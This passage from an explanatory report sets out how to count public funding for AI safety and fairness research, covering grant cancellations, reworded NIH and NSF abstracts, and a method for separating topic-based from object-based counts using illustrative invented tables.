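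The status of an award can change more than once. The Guardian (2025) reported in November that NSF had cancelled nearly 2,000 grants and that 420 were active again. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, on a wide range of topics, over claims that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks cancelled federal grants, notes that two of the 18 had already been cancelled once in 2025. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration can't cancel existing grants just because they don't match its new priorities.

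Every count therefore needs a date for its cancellation data. It also needs a label showing whether it measures the amount NSF originally awarded or the amount researchers could spend, since NSF pays a cancelled project's costs only up to the cancellation date.

#### Projects that kept their money and lost their label

A project can keep its funding and still drop out of a count if its abstract changes. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) showed this for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where software assigns awards to spending categories based on their text. In 2025 NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" (words about diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from some awards before releasing the money.

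Xie and colleagues followed projects that were in NIH's category for research on minority health in 2024 and continued to be funded. A year later, the category still included 773 of the 778 projects (99.4%) whose public summaries stayed the same, but only 44 of the 281 (15.7%) whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group.

Among the awards studied, the category's total fell by $554 million between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Projects that lost the label after a rewording had accounted for $125 million in 2024, equal to over a fifth of the net fall. Awards recorded as terminated accounted for only $72 million. Much of the rest came from other awards that were no longer in the 2025 data, partly offset by new ones.

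But some edits were substantive. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a group's name. For 49 projects, the new summary recast an aim, exposure, outcome or intervention that concerned the group. Whether the research itself changed can't be determined from the summaries alone.

No similar study of NSF seems to exist, but the wording of its abstracts has changed too. The word "women" appeared in more than 2% of them in 1990 and fewer than 1% in 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*. The analyst who did the count warned that the same ideas might continue under other names.

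Applicants may also change their language before anyone asks them to. The BMJ Group reports that the rate of diversity-related words in new NIH abstracts fell by half between October and November 2024, two months before the new administration took office. Government Executive (2026) describes climate researchers who changed their wording to continue their work.

Rewording could move AI grant money from one topic's total to another's. An applicant who would once have proposed to reduce racial bias in a language model might now propose "consistent performance for all users". A coder could reasonably file that under robustness, which would lower the fairness total and raise the robustness total even though the research was the same. The object of study would still be a language model. The harm condition is more vulnerable to rewording, at least with Nvidia's list, because the new abstract no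 longer mentions discrimination.

#### Separating the causes

Analysts can guard against this by coding the earliest public version of each abstract and keeping that code for as long as the award runs. They should also record cancellations in a separate column and apply any new counting rule to every year in the series.

Suppose an analyst reports $20 million for fairness in 2024 using a topic-based count, then switches to the two-part test and reports $1 million in 2026. Recounting 2026 by topic gives $13 million, so the new rule accounts for $12 million of the $19 million fall. The other $7 million might consist of:

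- $3 million in cancelled awards;
- $2 million in awards that ended and that NSF didn't replace;
- $2 million in continuing awards whose new abstracts no longer mention fairness.

Only the first two are cuts in funding, so the real fall is $5 million.

### Why an object-based count can rise by itself

Under Silva and Oduro's rule, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The rule would have produced part of this growth even if researchers' interest in safety had not changed, though some surely did come to care much more about it.

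Under this rule, a team that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 moves from "reliability" to "safety" even though its interests haven't changed. The changing mix of safety papers fits this explanation, with interpretability falling from 56% of them to 33% while work on attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro link the change to the spread of chat models.

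To separate the two causes in a grant count, an analyst can split the object-based share into two factors:

share of AI awards that pass = g × s.

Here g is the share of all AI awards that study general-purpose models, and s is the share of those awards that also address a path to severe harm. A rise in g means more researchers are working on general-purpose models, for whatever reason. A rise in s means more of this work is about severe harm, which is closer to what people mean by a change in priorities.

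Both of these invented cases produce the same growth from 0.5% to 6.4%:

| | g | s | Growth from g | Growth from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5% to 50% | 10% to 12.8% | 10 times | 1.3 times |
| Case B | 10% to 40% | 5% to 16% | 4 times | 3.2 times |

In case A, almost all of the change comes from the switch to general-purpose models, while in case B the priority given to severe harm has more than tripled. Silva and Oduro's published figures don't include g, so we can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth.

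Coders only have to record the system studied to measure g, and a random sample of 200 AI awards from each period is enough for a rough answer. If half of the awards in a sample are for work on general-purpose models, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

An analyst who has already sorted awards by topic can check more quickly by comparing robustness with capabilities, the federation's category for work on making AI more competent. If the share of awards studying language models rises from 5% to 50% in both categories, robustness researchers have shifted to language models along with the rest of the field. If it rises to 50% in robustness but only 30% in capabilities, they have shifted faster than the field.

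Growth that comes entirely from g still matters to a legislator, because it means more public money is going to the safety of general-purpose models. But it shows only that safety work has grown as fast as other research on those models.

### A table that gives both counts

Publishing a table from which readers can calculate either total is the simplest way to avoid arguments over which one is right. Each row is a topic, and each column is an object of study. The first number in each cell is the total funding, and the range in brackets is the part that addresses a path to severe harm. The low end of the range counts only awards with a definite "yes", and the high end adds those marked "cannot tell". The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

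| Topic | General-purpose AI | Other AI | Object unclear | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 14 (6–11) | 34 (2–4) | 12 (1–8) | 60 |
| Interpretability | 10 (1–4) | 7 (0–0) | 3 (0–1) | 20 |
| Fairness | 9 (0–1) | 9 (0–0) | 2 (0–0) | 20 |
| Alignment and misuse | 7 (4–6) | 1 (0–0) | 2 (0–2) | 10 |
| **Total** | **40 (11–22)** | **51 (2–4)** | **19 (1–11)** | **110** |

"Other AI" covers narrow systems and research on machine learning in general. Stand-in systems that meet the strict clause go under general-purpose AI.

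Readers can get a topic-based count by adding up the last column for the topics they want. Robustness, interpretability and fairness together come to $100 million, and all four topics come to $110 million.

An object-based count has a lower limit of $11 million, the amount under general-purpose AI with a definite path to severe harm. Adding the unclear harm paths in that column brings the total to $22 million, and adding everything that might qualify under "Object unclear" brings it to the upper limit of $33 million. By the same method, robustness falls from $60 million to between $6 million and $19 million, and fairness falls from $20 million to between zero and $1 million.

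Readers can also see totals that neither count provides. The $40 million covers all spending on these topics for general-purpose AI, whatever the harm, and the $2–4 million under "Other AI" covers severe risks from other systems.

An analyst who wants to show the effect of the harm threshold needs a second row for fairness. With Nvidia's list, the first cell of that row might be 9 (6–9) instead of 9 (0–1), and the first two columns would otherwise stay the same.

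A note under the table should state the harm threshold, the definition of general-purpose AI, the date of the cancellation data, and whether the amounts are estimated totals or money already committed. If the table covers several years, it also needs a line showing g, the share of all AI awards that study general-purpose models.
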